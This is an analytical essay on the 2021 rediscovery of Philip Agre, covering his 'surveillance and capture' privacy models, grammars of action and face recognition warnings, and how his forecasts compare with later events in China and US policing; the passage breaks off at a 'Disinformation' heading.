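# The 2021 rediscovery of Philip Agre as a prophet of surveillance technology

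## Who Philip Agre was and what the 2021 profile said about him

Philip E. Agre is an American computer scientist who trained in artificial intelligence (AI) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then left the field to study the social and political side of computing. In the 1990s and early 2000s he wrote about privacy, the Internet and the way technical people think. He published some of this work in academic journals and sent much of it by e-mail to subscribers around the world. On 12 August 2021 the *Washington Post* published Reed Albergotti's profile of him, headlined "He predicted the dark side of the Internet 30 years ago ..." Agre had by then been out of public life for more than a decade. Bloggers and news digests shared the profile, and at least some of their readers had never heard of him.

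### From artificial intelligence to the politics of networks

In *Net Presence*, an essay about his own online reputation, Agre (1994) wrote that he first used the Arpanet, the research network that grew into the Internet, in 1978, when he was an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at the University of Maryland. He later joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT and received his doctorate in 1988. There he and a fellow student, David Chapman, developed a method of writing down small episodes of daily life, such as silverware sliding into the garbage disposal while Agre washed the dishes, to see how people actually carry out everyday activities. He became convinced that AI should start from routine dealings with a familiar world rather than from problem-solving inside the head.

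*Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (Agre, 1997) describes his intellectual development largely through changes in how he read. His training had taught him to treat every text as the specification of a mechanism, so he could not understand philosophers such as Martin Heidegger until he stopped translating them into engineering and learned their own language. The Hertz Foundation, whose purpose was to support military research, funded his first five years as a graduate student, and he spent some of that time studying phenomenology and literary theory.

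For several years Agre tried to reform AI from within the field. He proposed what he called critical technical practice, in which technical workers would examine the assumptions built into their methods as part of their daily work. Colleagues usually answered that if he had a better idea, he should write a program that beat theirs. Agre thought this demand unfair because it required him to state his disagreement in the vocabulary he was disagreeing with. He eventually moved to social science.

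Agre then held several short-term jobs, including posts at the University of Chicago and the University of Sussex. By 1994 he was an assistant professor of communication at the University of California, San Diego. He later moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he taught information studies. The Post profile mistakenly places him at UCLA in 1994, a common error. Elon University's database of early Internet predictions correctly places him in San Diego in its entry for *Net Presence*, but its entry for his February 1994 newsletter places him in Los Angeles.

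That newsletter was *The Network Observer*, a monthly on networks and democracy that Agre edited from January 1994 to July 1996. He also ran a mailing list, the Red Rock Eater News Service, which grew out of a list his friends kept in graduate school. By August 1994 it had about 1,500 subscribers in 37 countries. Only Agre could post to it, and for about a decade he sent out whatever he found interesting, except commercial messages. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *What's big, and red, and doesn't seem to eat rocks anymore?* (2007), recalled an intellectual education that came partly from Agre's comments on cheap pens, graduate school, Václav Havel, *Bush v. Gore* and a handful of other subjects, which did not include surveillance.

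A third outlet was the Risks Digest, an online forum about the dangers of computer systems, to which Agre sent summaries of newspaper stories with a point of his own at the end. Reporters often contacted him about the stories, but his "larger academic points", he wrote, "rarely provoke more than a little visible uptake". He immediately added that he meant uptake visible to him. This was the closest he came in the essay to the complaint that the *Post* would make on his behalf 27 years later.

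Agre left UCLA in 2009, and that autumn his sister reported him missing. *Phil Agre, missing ex-UCLA professor, found safe* (Roderick, 2010) reports that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department found him in good health on 16 January 2010. He has stayed out of public life since and has taken no part in his own revival, neither endorsing nor correcting the forecasts that others now credit to him. UCLA still hosts much of his writing through his old home page, under a notice that the pages are there as a record and that nobody actively maintains them.

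### The five claims

In the opening of the Post profile, which the blog Roughly Daily reprinted at length, Albergotti credited Agre with five forecasts:

1. Computers would one day make possible the mass collection of data on everything in society, and this would change and simplify human behaviour.
2. Many different bodies would collect the data for many different purposes, in place of a single "big brother" government, and people would willingly part with facts about their most personal fears and desires.
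3. Face recognition would lend itself to authoritarian misuse.
4. People would be unable to resist well-made disinformation.
5. AI would serve dark purposes if nobody subjected it to moral and philosophical inquiry.

Albergotti gave more support for some of these claims than for others. He tied the first two to Agre's 1994 academic paper "Surveillance and Capture", which set out two ways of thinking about privacy, and quoted a line from it on how worrying developments can pass as "not so bad" because they lack the horrors of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Albergotti put the other three in a single sentence, without giving a date or title. The headline's "30 years" is a fair rounding for the 1994 paper but less fair for face recognition, since the essay against that technology on Agre's list of publications dates from 2001. Unlike the other claims, the fifth is a conditional warning, and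 it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong.

Albergotti then claimed that "no one listened" to Agre. Marc Rotenberg, who edited a book on technology and privacy with Agre and now heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, gave the paper the profile's most widely repeated quote: "We're living in the aftermath of ignoring people like Phil." (The Post profile dates their book to 1998, but Agre's own list has 1997.) Rotenberg's phrase "people like Phil" makes Agre one of a group, whereas the headline presents him as a lone man whom the public ignored.

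Agre had earlier rejected a rather similar role for himself. In his 1997 account of his years in AI, he wrote that he did not want to come across as Jesus among the Pharisees, the hero who exposes the corruption of the learned but cannot persuade them. He credited a friend who had read the draft with warning him about this. He was writing about his quarrel with AI researchers, not about privacy, so the passage isn't evidence of what he thought of the Post profile, but it does show that he distrusted this kind of story as a way of telling his own life.

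### Why 2021 was ready for the story

Albergotti's profile in the Post repeatedly linked Agre's old texts to recent news. On 6 January 2021, a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters had stormed the United States Capitol. Albergotti reported that Agre's former colleagues had been thinking about him more in recent years and rereading his work, as the Internet's unchecked growth eroded democracy and contributed to that uprising. The profile also mentioned that people were using data from advertising networks and mobile apps to sway elections and, in at least one case, to out a gay priest. For a reader of 2021, the priest's case was a concrete example of the second claim, because apps and advertisers had gathered the data in the ordinary course of business, without a Big Brother watching anyone.

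Distrust of the platforms predated the riot. Two weeks after the profile, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *Everyone loves collecting data, nobody loves analyzing it later* (2021), quoted an essay by Joseph Bernstein in *Harper's* on the "techlash", the hostile coverage and political pressure that technology companies faced after the Brexit vote and Trump's election. Bernstein called the coverage "belatedly brutal". If journalists felt that they had been slow to criticize the companies, Agre's early warnings made him a good subject. Bernstein also remarked that Facebook could hardly deny its influence over people, because it sells that influence to advertisers.

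The items shared alongside the profile suggest the same thing. Jayakumar (2021), in *Tech and Society*, posted the profile's headline on the day it appeared, directly above a line saying that a country can have democracy or a surveillance society but not both, and above a piece on what Facebook has in common with the share-trading app Robinhood. The news digest WhoWhatWhy, in *He Predicted the Dark Side of the Internet 30 Years Ago*, listed the profile with a report on private number-plate cameras in American suburbs and another on people who reject germ theory and find their experts on Facebook. These selections show what the people who recommended the profile had on their minds, but they don't prove why anyone clicked on it.

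Agre was not the only early critic to be credited later with predicting the Internet's problems. Boing Boing's *In the early 1990s, this guy predicted how the Internet would turn out* is about Richard Sclove, a writer on democracy and technology who forecast in 1994 that a few very large companies would come to dominate online commerce. Readers who discussed the post admired Sclove's foresight and argued over whether regulation could have made any difference, but they did not mention Agre. People were evidently interested in anyone who had made such predictions early.

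### The first reactions

Most of the early notices repeated the profile without examining Agre's own writing. Roughly Daily placed him in a "handful" of people with exceptional foresight, along with the novelist Vernor Vinge and the sociologist Sherry Turkle, copied Albergotti's paragraphs and linked to Agre's papers. WhoWhatWhy, which had less room, kept the mass collection of data, face recognition, disinformation and AI, and ended with the sentence in which Agre "simply dropped off the face of the Earth". It replaced the second claim, that Big Brother was the wrong picture, with an ellipsis. Agre had argued this in his newsletter in February 1994, in a passage that Elon University preserves, where he wrote that such images "really are not adequate". Without that claim, his forecast becomes a much less interesting prediction that computers would collect a lot of data.

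In *Who Was / Is Philip Agre?*, the writer Seth Lorinczi (2021) said he was not qualified to discuss Agre's work in any depth. He was gripped by the story of a man who understood AI in technical detail, taught himself to read philosophy, became frightened by what he saw, and vanished. Lorinczi also retold a Greek legend involving Cassandra, the Trojan priestess whose true prophecies nobody believed. In it, King Eurypylus opens a trunk that Cassandra has left behind, glimpses an image of the god Dionysus inside and loses his mind. Lorinczi then asked, "What did Philip Agre see?" Taken literally, the comparison casts Agre as the king and implies that he withdrew because of what he foresaw, but Lorinczi offered no evidence for that.

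Lorinczi, who quoted nothing by Agre, also expanded the forecast. Albergotti had written mostly about computers and data, with AI coming last. In Lorinczi's version, Agre predicted that AI specifically would upend privacy, belief and the line between information and misinformation, and the subheading refers to a whole world "in thrall to AI". Some of this may be later hindsight, because Lorinczi revised the piece after 2021 and the text does not show which sentences are old.

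Karen Coyle, a librarian, had known Agre's work when it was new. In 1994 she gave a talk called "Access, not Just Wires" at a meeting of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an activist group. She complained that people were discussing the Internet in terms of routers and modems, with no thought for organising or preserving information or making it usable without a computing degree. She also predicted expensive economic reports for some and a cheap online tabloid for everyone else. Agre wrote about the talk in *The Network Observer* that October. Coyle was annoyed that he drew a point about gender from it, which had not been her topic.

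On the day of the Post profile, Coyle went back to that issue and quoted it at length. Agre had argued that "exploring", then the standard word for using the net, was a metaphor rooted in a male history of colonial expansion and heroic failure, and that it would not appeal to people who had not grown up with those meanings. He had asked why the browsing programs of the day made the space being explored look empty when it was full of other people. He had hoped for an Internet that had something like a library's reference service and whose users knew how to write clearly, resolve conflicts and ask for help without feeling powerless.

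Coyle's is the only early response that discusses a text in any detail, and that text is unrelated to the five claims. She remembered Agre as a reformer with hopes for the network, and she found those hopes painful to reread. She wrote that in 1994 "none of us" knew that some people would come to experience the Internet entirely through sites like Facebook and Twitter, and that "we" never anticipated that Russian bots and promoters of the QAnon conspiracy theory would hold sway there. She did not say whether her "we" included Agre. If it did, her recollection fits poorly with the fourth claim. Agre's disappearance also interested her, and towards the end she guessed at why he had left, with no more evidence than Lorinczi had.

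A reader who commented on Coyle's post had first heard of Agre that day, from the *Post*. The reader had already found the April 1994 issue of *The Network Observer*, picked out Agre's remarks on education and democracy, and promised to read more. Agre had described a similar effect of press coverage in 1994, after the *New York Times* called him an "expert" and a member of an online discussion list promptly counted him among the "prominent net citizens". He suspected that newspapers and broadcasters could make a person's standing on the net official.

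In November, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2021) posted that he had been rereading Agre and had forgotten how good many of the essays were. He picked out two, one about research communities and one about the networked university. The profile may not have prompted his rereading.

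## What Agre meant by capture, and why he set it against surveillance

The profile's claims about mass data collection go back to "Surveillance and Capture: Two Models of Privacy", which Agre published in the journal *The Information Society* in 1994. Agre traced the usual picture people have in mind when they worry about privacy to historical experience of secret police, and called it the surveillance model. He compared it with a less familiar capture model, based on the ordinary practice of computer system designers, who reorganise an activity so that a computer can track it as it happens. In the "not so bad" line that the *Post* quoted, Agre was criticising the surveillance model. Someone who judges new technology against *Nineteen Eighty-Four* will see no threat to privacy in a stock-control system.

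### Two pictures of lost privacy

One of the paper's examples is the Active Badge, which research laboratories were testing at the time. Cambridge University Computer Laboratory's *The Active Badge System* describes a small device that sends out a unique infra-red signal every ten seconds. Networked sensors in each office pick up the signal, so a computer can identify the room the wearer is in. European universities installed more than 1,500 badges and 2,000 sensors.

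Someone who holds the surveillance model will describe the badge in visual metaphors, calling it an eye or saying that Big Brother is watching. Agre's metaphors for capture come from language. A computer can record an activity only if the activity reaches it in units for which it has symbols. It then has to parse those units, working out how they fit together, much as a reader does with the words of a sentence.

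Surveillance, as people usually imagine it, also does not change the activity being watched. Secret police, for example, want a suspect to carry on as normal. Capture requires people to do things differently, and they generally know about it because they press the button or swipe the card themselves.

The harm also looks different in each model. In the surveillance model, somebody invades a private territory, typically the home, and the argument is about rights and consent. In the capture model, the concern is how designers have restructured an activity using a catalogue of standard parts. When a nurse has to choose a patient's complaint from a menu of codes, nobody has entered anyone's private space, but the menu has changed how the nurse works.

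The surveillance model also involves a single bureaucracy, usually the state's, with a single set of files and a deliberate political purpose. Agre thought capture happened in many separate workplaces, each with its own systems and reasons. He called its aims philosophical, by which he meant that designers were trying to rebuild untidy human activities to fit a mathematical formalism, which they believed was the real order underneath. He had seen the same way of thinking in AI. Such aims can still have political results, as he acknowledged when he returned to the subject in 2001 and mentioned fights over control.

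In the lecture slides *Data Studies 2020 // S11*, Velasco (2020) puts these contrasts in a table and stresses that the two models are not mutually exclusive. The Active Badge can fit both, because a manager could secretly read its location records and also rewrite office procedure so that the badge opens doors and signs people in to meetings.

The word "capture" already had two senses in computing when Agre adopted it. A till captures an order when it takes in the data. A database design captures a distinction, such as the one between permanent and temporary staff, when it can express that distinction cleanly. Agre noticed how easily people switched between the two senses. A designer who talks about collecting facts has usually already decided what kinds of facts there will be.

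### Grammars of action

Agre called the result of that decision a "grammar of action," a fixed set of units into which a computer system divides an activity, with rules for combining them. He meant "grammar" in the sense used in formal language theory, a branch of mathematics, where a grammar is a finite set of symbols and rules that determines which sequences are well formed.

An invented parcel firm makes a convenient example. Suppose that its computer recognises four events in the life of a parcel: loaded, failed attempt, delivered and returned. Every history starts with "loaded". The courier may try the address twice, and after a second failure the parcel goes back to the sender. These rules generate exactly three complete histories:

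- loaded, delivered;
- loaded, failed attempt, delivered;
- loaded, failed attempt, failed attempt, returned.

The rules cover each parcel but not the route, so the courier can take the streets in any order. But the firm's computer cannot represent a parcel left with a neighbour. A courier who leaves one there must either break the rules or describe the event as something else.

### Five stages on a parcel round

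*Changing Places* (Agre, 2001), an essay about wireless and portable devices, set out the stages by which designers bring an activity under such a grammar: analysis, articulation, imposition, instrumentation and elaboration. Agre's running example was a library. In the July 1994 issue of his newsletter, an extract of which Elon University preserves, he wrote that wireless links let trucking companies capture the workings of their trucks on the road, and that bar codes let warehouse computers keep track of materials, for good and ill.

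In the analysis stage, a systems analyst studies the activity and reduces it to elementary things and actions. In a library, the things might be patrons and books, and the actions might be checking a book out, returning it or declaring it missing. An analyst who rides along with a courier would list parcels, vans, addresses and the four events above, but probably not carrying a heavy box upstairs for a customer.

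In articulation, the analyst writes the grammar by working out rules that generate every sequence the institution permits, as with the three parcel histories. The rules may follow customs that the workers already observe but haven't written down.

The next stage is imposition, in which the institution gives the grammar force by inducing or obliging people to act in ways that a computer can parse. Agre mentioned step-by-step procedures, hallways that make people pass through places in a set order, and the theft detector and guard at a library door, which stop people from leaving with books they haven't checked out. The parcel firm might build its depot so that couriers can reach the vans only through a scanning bay, and discipline couriers who leave parcels unscanned.

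Instrumentation means installing the social and technical machinery that does the parsing. (Velasco's slides call this stage "instrumentalisation", which is not Agre's word.) The library puts bar codes on its books, and the firm gives its couriers handheld scanners that report each event with a time and a place. This stage may happen at the same time as imposition or much later. Double-entry bookkeeping imposed a grammar on the handling of money long before computers, and a courier's paper delivery sheet, with its column for signatures, could do the same for parcels. Where people already do everything through a computer, there is hardly anything to install, because the units of the grammar are the users' commands.

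In the elaboration stage, people use the accumulated records. The uses Agre lists include surveillance, marketing, publishing, giving advice, evaluating performance and controlling quality. A delivery firm can tell a customer where a parcel is and rank its couriers by speed. Velasco's example of the five stages is CompStat, the crime-statistics system associated with the New York police. His slides include the remark that "the crime rate itself became the boss", and he concludes that data was a means in the original design but eventually became the end.

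Agre expected people to resist capture. He wrote that participants may balk at the extra effort or use the system superficially, that data entry may make them worse at the job, and that political struggles may break out over surveillance and control. On the parcel round, couriers could oppose the scanners through a union before the firm brings them in. Once the scanners are in use, a courier who is running late might quietly scan a whole street's parcels as delivered at the first door, or record a failed attempt without ringing the bell. A courier who leaves a parcel with a neighbour records it as "delivered" because no other event fits. All of these records follow the grammar but are false. The firm may respond by demanding a photograph of each doorstep, or it may give in and add "left with neighbour" to the list of events, in which case the couriers have changed the grammar.

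System designers face a trade-off, because a system that imposes more structure can do more but also makes more work for the people who enter the data. Agre's example was software that records the reasons behind engineers' decisions. If it requires engineers to break their reasoning into very small units, entering them slows the design work, and the records may not be worth the effort.

### Capture and the cost of a transaction

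The 1994 paper also makes an economic argument, which starts from Ronald Coase's question in the 1930s of why firms exist if markets are efficient. Coase answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check that the supplier has kept them. When these transaction costs are high, it is cheaper to hire someone and give orders.

Agre argued that capture lowers the costs. Once an activity comes in standard units and leaves a record, a buyer can specify, price and verify each unit. He therefore expected market relations to extend into productive activity in finer and finer detail. He accepted that this would increase efficiency but worried about the social harm. On the parcel round, for example, a firm that can check every delivery from a scan has less need of a supervisor, and it can pay self-employed drivers by the parcel instead of employees by the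 week.

The argument is incomplete, however, because the same scans also make it cheaper to supervise employees, which gives firms a reason to keep the work in-house. Whether capture pushes work out into the market depends on which falls further, the cost of supervision or the cost of market transactions, and that can't be determined from the idea of a grammar of action alone.

### The panopticon and the connected car

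Scholars who later took up capture mostly used it to argue with other theories. The best known of these concerns the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. The philosopher Michel Foucault made it an image of modern power in general. In an overview of surveillance theory, Galič and colleagues treat Bentham and Foucault as the foundation and describe a second phase in which writers such as Gilles Deleuze looked for alternatives suited to a networked society.

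Hull (2019) brought Agre into this debate in a blog post, *Lessons from Agre on Privacy as Capture (Part 2)*. He thought that capture was particularly applicable to worries about big data, and that it helped with a limitation many readers had found in Foucault, whose account of disciplinary power takes the panopticon as its ideal image. The example of the parcel round partly supports Hull. An inmate of the panopticon obeys because a guard may be looking, whereas the courier scans the parcel because it cannot otherwise leave the depot. Agre gave up the image of the watchtower, but he still drew on Foucault. *Changing Places* describes how buildings and institutions together make people into patients, jurors or diners, and says that this is what Foucault meant by power.

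Writers can also use the word "surveillance" without taking the panopticon as their model. Real Life's *Outside the tower* (2019) summarises an essay by the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who distinguishes technology companies' surveillance from Bentham's. The panopticon was meant to get the greatest effect from the least actual watching, by getting people to police themselves. On Andrejevic's account, the companies have no use for anyone's inner life and aim to do away with the very idea of an inner life.

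In *Infrastructural Surveillance*, Gekker and Hind (2019) argue that connected and self-driving cars fit neither of Agre's models, and they propose a third. By their makers' account, such cars must monitor passengers and surroundings totally to run at all. Gekker and Hind list four features of the new model: the pooling of data, protocols that limit which actions are possible, a preference for distributed forms of governance, and the enclosure of the driver in a personal bubble of sovereign power. They argue that in capture an activity is assembled from standard parts that an institution has already defined, whereas the cars bring new ontologies, or inventories of the kinds of thing a system recognises.

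Agre had seen part of this difficulty. *Changing Places* offers designers a way to avoid capture, which is to impose no grammar on anyone and let a machine guess from rough signs. He discussed a public display with a camera that tracked the heads of passers-by and treated a glance as a sign of interest. He thought that people who noticed the effect of their head movements would want to control the display and would then need clear commands, which would bring capture back. This applies to a driver, but much less to a pedestrian whom a passing car has just classified, since the pedestrian has no command to give and may not know that anything has happened. Gekker and Hind's argument is well supported on that point, although their model, with its total watching and its limits on what people can do, looks to some extent like Agre's two models combined.

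### Whether a few platforms spoil the argument

The most direct use of Agre against the word "surveillance" came in an essay of about 2023 by a media scholar dissatisfied with Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean an economy that profits from recording, predicting and shaping behaviour. The scholar argued that "surveillance" suggests something visual and centralised, and so misdescribes the power of Google and Facebook, which Agre's linguistic and decentralised model describes better. If a prison metaphor is needed, the scholar added, the computer is a panopticon turned inside out, with guards all round the edge and the object of their attention in the middle.

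Capture explains a problem that Zuboff's term can hide. In *The Surveillance Business*, Lucas objected that in her account the trouble is fundamentally "a bad business model running amok". The problem Agre described would remain even without that business model. A public hospital that carries no advertising, for example, still has to fit its patients into codes.

Capture describes only some of what the platforms themselves do. When someone on Facebook adds a friend or presses the "like" button, the company captures the act almost exactly as Agre described, in units its designers defined. When an advertising network follows the same person from one website to another and infers their interests, it imposes no grammar that the person knows of and does not disturb what they are doing. In Agre's comparison, such unobtrusive watching counts as surveillance.

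Agre described capture as decentralised, but a few companies now hold a great deal of the data. A reader who took only that word from him might have looked in the wrong direction, and Richard Sclove's forecast of the same year was the better warning on this point. *The threat of surveillance capitalism*, Gray's (2019) review of Zuboff, begins from unprecedented inequalities of knowledge and of the power that comes with it. Hill's *The Curse of Concentration* reviews a short book in which the writer Cory Doctorow partly criticises Zuboff, and Hill's title puts the emphasis on concentration.

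A defender of Agre can reply that he was describing where activities are reorganised, not where the records end up. A thousand firms may each divide up their own work for their own reasons, and a single company may later buy or host all the resulting records. The five stages are consistent with this, and standard units make it easier because records in the same format are simple to merge.

That reply works for the parcel firm and the hospital. It works less well for a platform whose designers write one grammar of friends, likes and shares and impose it on users all over the world. There, both articulation and storage are centralized, and Agre's picture of many local practices no longer fits. Capture remains a good account of how what people do becomes data. It explains little about why so few companies came to own so much of that data. Explaining that requires the economics of monopoly, which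 is missing from the 1994 argument about cheaper transactions.

### The trouble with "prophet of surveillance"

It is awkward to remember Agre as the man who predicted surveillance, because he had argued in print that surveillance was a poor model for much of what computers do. People who think in terms of surveillance will ask for limits on secret watching and for the consent of the watched. Those demands don't address the problem of the courier, who knows about the scanner and agreed to it on taking the job, but has no say in which events it recognises or what the firm does with the records.

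Agre still used the word "surveillance", listing it in 2001 among the uses of captured data, and he had a reason to take the popular picture of it seriously. *Imagining Surveillance*, a 1999 draft comparing the films *1984* and *Enemy of the State*, starts from the idea that privacy policy needs public legitimacy, so its basic concepts must match how ordinary people imagine privacy. They imagine it largely through Big Brother. By that reasoning, a newspaper that wanted readers to care about Agre had some excuse for a dark headline.

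The Post profile also keeps more of Agre's argument than the label does. Its first two claims, as Roughly Daily reprinted them, come close to capture but reverse the order. A reader would think that computers gather data and people's behaviour changes as a result. In Agre's five stages, the institution changes what people do before useful records begin to accumulate, because otherwise the computer could record very little.

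## How the predictions credited to Agre compare with what he wrote and what happened

A prediction is testable only if it names an outcome, comes with a date or a condition, and could turn out wrong. The sociologist Gary Marx published testable forecasts about privacy (Marx 1994) and assessed them himself in a 2020 note. He admitted to a single miss, which was that he had expected people to carry their medical records on a card, but the records went to the cloud. Agre made few testable predictions. Most of what the Post profile credited to him comes from analyses of systems already in use, or from warnings about what would follow if nobody acted.

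### Data collection on everything, by everyone

The first claim was that computers would allow mass collection of data on everything in society, and that this would change and simplify human behaviour. "Surveillance and Capture" mainly analysed existing technology, such as the Active Badge, and the trucks and warehouses in Agre's July 1994 newsletter were already being tracked electronically. His one comment about the future, in the extract that Elon University preserves, was that people would find it hard to get a computer's help with an activity without risking some of their privacy. He gave no date, but people still face this trade-off.

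Data collection has expanded greatly since then. Peterson (2020), in *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State*, described Police Cloud, a programme that China's Ministry of Public Security launched in 2015. It links people's identity cards to camera footage, medical history, supermarket memberships, delivery records, hotel stays and petitions to the government. Officials wanted dossiers that would update in real time, but incomplete data and incompatible systems hindered this effort.

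The first half of the claim therefore describes the present fairly well, and Agre deserves credit for it more as an analyst than as a forecaster. The second half is hard to judge with any confidence because nobody has proposed a measure of how simple behaviour is. For example, a courier who scans a whole street's parcels at the first door simplifies the record but probably makes the job a little more complicated.

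Agre did argue, as the second claim says, that many organisations collect data for their own reasons, and events have proved him right. But the profile left out his prediction about what would follow. In 2001 he told readers to assume that "any technology that captures personal information will be used for government purposes". This was a firm forecast, and better than the profile's version, in which the many collectors replace Big Brother.

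Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagined how this might work in the United States. In his opening scene, federal agencies legally buy bulk data and use it to identify the protesters behind anonymous accounts. Using an X account just once to log in to a delivery service is enough to link the account to a name. The scene is hypothetical, but Ball had spoken to police staff, former intelligence agents and people inside the large AI companies, and he wrote that all the technology in it was already in widespread use. In the scene, shops and apps, rather than the government, had built most of the collection system.

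Part of the second claim is that people willingly reveal their most personal fears and desires. This fits Agre's texts only loosely. Capture, as he described it, happens in the open, but a courier who scans a parcel is not confiding anything personal. Agre presented the idea that people gladly trade information for something of value as his opponents' argument, and replied that face recognition cameras collect information without people's permission.

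Other writers had discussed much of this before Agre. Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, wrote in the 1980s about "dataveillance", the monitoring of people through their data records. In *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), the communication scholar Oscar Gandy described how organisations use personal data to classify people. In *Reflections on The Panoptic Sort*, Ananny (2022) recalled first reading the book as a computer science student who mostly wanted to know how to get users' consent efficiently. When he reread it, he found a warning that people who want to organise for privacy have to do it on systems whose owners profit from watching them. Gandy's work is more useful for understanding consumers, whom advertisers sort without asking them to enter anything, while Agre's is more useful for understanding workers who have to enter the data themselves.

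### The case against face recognition

The third claim, that face recognition would lend itself to authoritarian misuse, is better supported. Whole Earth (2001) printed an excerpt from Agre's "Your Face Is Not a Bar Code" in its winter issue, and Agre kept a longer version on his website and later updated it.

Agre was responding to the January 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa, where fans did not know that software was comparing their faces with a database of alleged criminals. According to a press release in the archives of the Politech mailing list, Graphco Technologies provided face recognition at the stadium and in Ybor City, Tampa's nightlife district, from 21 to 28 January. Tampa's police later used such a system in Ybor City, where it drew on 36 cameras, according to Communications of the ACM.

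Before Agre objected to face recognition, privacy groups were already warning that cameras might track people's every move, from the grocery store to the road, as the American Civil Liberties Union reported in *Firm Defends "Snooper Bowl" Technology* (2001). Agre went further and asked for a ban on automatic face recognition in all public places, including shopping malls. He accepted the technology for guarding weapons or nuclear materials, and for comparing an arrested person's mug shot with earlier mug shots.

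He argued mainly that the cameras could be abused. Separate organisations could link their cameras and follow an unidentified person from place to place, then add the name as soon as one of them learned it. Criminals might get hold of the records and study a victim's movements. People would be less likely to do anything in public that offended powerful interests. The cameras could also track people without their knowledge, whereas a fingerprint reader requires the person to touch it.

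He also expected shops to use the technology. Sales staff might see a customer's credit report before the customer asked about anything, which would put the customer at a disadvantage in bargaining. Whitfield Diffie, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, described much the same use in Nextgov's *Recognizing facial ID possibilities* (2001).

Agre wrote that the chance of a false match grows in proportion to the size of the database, which is nearly right. If the software wrongly matches two different faces with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then comparing a passer-by with *N* stored faces has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* chance of producing at least one false match. This is close to *Np* as long as *Np* is small. If *p* were one in a million, for example, a database of 1,000 faces would produce a false match for about one passer-by in 1,000, and a database of 100,000 for nearly one in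 ten.

In more than half of the printed text, Agre replies to people who defended the technology. One defence was that the database held only wanted criminals. Agre answered that the public had to take this on trust, that such lists contain mistakes, and that their owners would keep adding to them, starting with people whom a business had ejected as troublemakers and moving on to shoplifters, missing persons and parents behind on child support. He was soon proved right in Tampa, where the database also included people who might have "valuable intelligence" for the police, according to an American Civil Liberties Union report that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) quoted.

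Another defence was that a face is already a kind of bar code, since anyone can recognise it. Agre pointed out that a witness cannot hand over a memory of a face, which is why the police need trained artists. A machine, by contrast, computes a description that its owner can store, send and compare with sightings elsewhere. Others argued that plain-clothes officers could already follow anyone. Agre conceded that the technology did nothing qualitatively new, but objected that it would amplify old dangers, such as political repression, beyond what a democracy can bear.

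After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he added a reply to people who thought that wartime required giving up some liberties. He wrote that many security measures do not restrict liberty, and he suggested teaching martial arts to flight attendants. But Bowyer (2004) cites a poll taken just after the attacks in which 86% of Americans favoured using face recognition to look for suspected terrorists, and six months later the figure was still 81%.

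Face recognition worked badly at the time. In a four-week test at Palm Beach International Airport, 15 employees whose faces were in the database made 958 attempts to pass a checkpoint, and the system stopped them 455 times while raising 1,081 false alarms. *Face the Facts*, the article that reported the test, emphasized that face recognition did not work. That objection was bound to weaken as the software improved. Agre also complained about errors, but most of his case would apply more strongly to a system that made none.

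Agre's weakest argument was the slippery slope, his view that it was nearly impossible to stop a government from widening its use of a surveillance technology once it was in place. But Tampa dropped its system in August 2003 because it had never correctly identified a suspect.

### China, twenty years on

Agre warned that if freer countries pioneered face recognition, countries with hardly any civil liberties would be more likely to deploy it. He then wrote, "In twenty years, at current rates of progress, it will be feasible" for China's government to use the technology to follow "the public movements of everyone in the country". This forecast can be checked because it has an outcome, a condition and a deadline of 2021, the year of the Post profile. But Agre claimed only that universal tracking would be feasible, not that China would do it.

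Peterson's evidence comes from October 2020, a little before the deadline. By then the authorities had been building national camera networks for 15 years. One of them, Skynet, reportedly had 20 million cameras by 2018. Another, Sharp Eyes, was supposed to cover the countryside completely and in real time by 2020. State media claimed that Skynet could scan the whole population in one second with 99.8% accuracy. But a vice president of Megvii, a leading Chinese face recognition company, said the technology could not run around the clock and would need a supercomputer to scan more than 1,000 faces at a time. Peterson also reported that video data was still held in separate systems and that no reliable count existed of the cameras equipped for face recognition.

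Surveillance in Xinjiang came closer to what Agre had described. A police platform there combined face recognition cameras with tracking of phones, vehicles and identity cards, and alerted officers to people who drove someone else's car or used "too much" electricity. Peterson linked the platform to the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, between one and three million of whom were forced to undergo political indoctrination.

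On this evidence, Agre's forecast looks right about the direction but somewhat early. By his deadline, China had the programmes and the ambition, but it had not shown that it could use facial recognition to track everyone in the country. Even in Xinjiang, the police relied heavily on phones and identity cards.

His reasoning holds up less consistently. He expected face recognition to spread because cameras, storage and processing would become cheap, even if recognition did not advance much. But recognition also improved, after companies such as Hikvision took up deep learning in the 2010s. He was right that technology from freer countries would help. Before the Beijing Olympics, Klein's *China's All-Seeing Eye* reported that American technology and investment had helped build a network that had put some 200,000 cameras in Shenzhen in two years. But China later became an exporter too, and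 by Peterson's count at least 80 countries have adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008.

### Police use elsewhere

Agre also predicted that face recognition in general would "grow explosively and become pervasive unless action is taken now". It did grow in the United States. About 20 years after the first police systems, Asia Society found that several hundred state and local agencies had developed or acquired the technology. Most used it to identify someone from a photograph or video after the event, a use Agre had not stressed, but a growing number had begun to use it live.

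Agre had pointed out that driving-licence offices already held large collections of identified faces. *You Cannot Encrypt Your Face* reports that such photographs have put more than half of American adults into police face recognition networks. The paper also describes a case close to the political use Agre feared, in which police in Baltimore County apparently used the technology to identify people protesting over the death of Freddie Gray.

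More recent accounts describe a technology that is widespread but unevenly used. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) lists city-scale face recognition grids among current surveillance tools. Ball remarked that London is full of cameras whose recordings nobody watches, and argued that AI removes this protection because software can watch them. He wrote that whether surveillance becomes total now depends only on policy and budgets.

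Agre thought that no ban on face recognition would pass without overwhelming public pressure. Some local governments have now passed bans, roughly two decades after he called for one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has campaigned since 2019 for bans on government use, keeps a library of these ordinances. They are narrower than the ban Agre proposed, which would also have covered shops.

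### Disinformation

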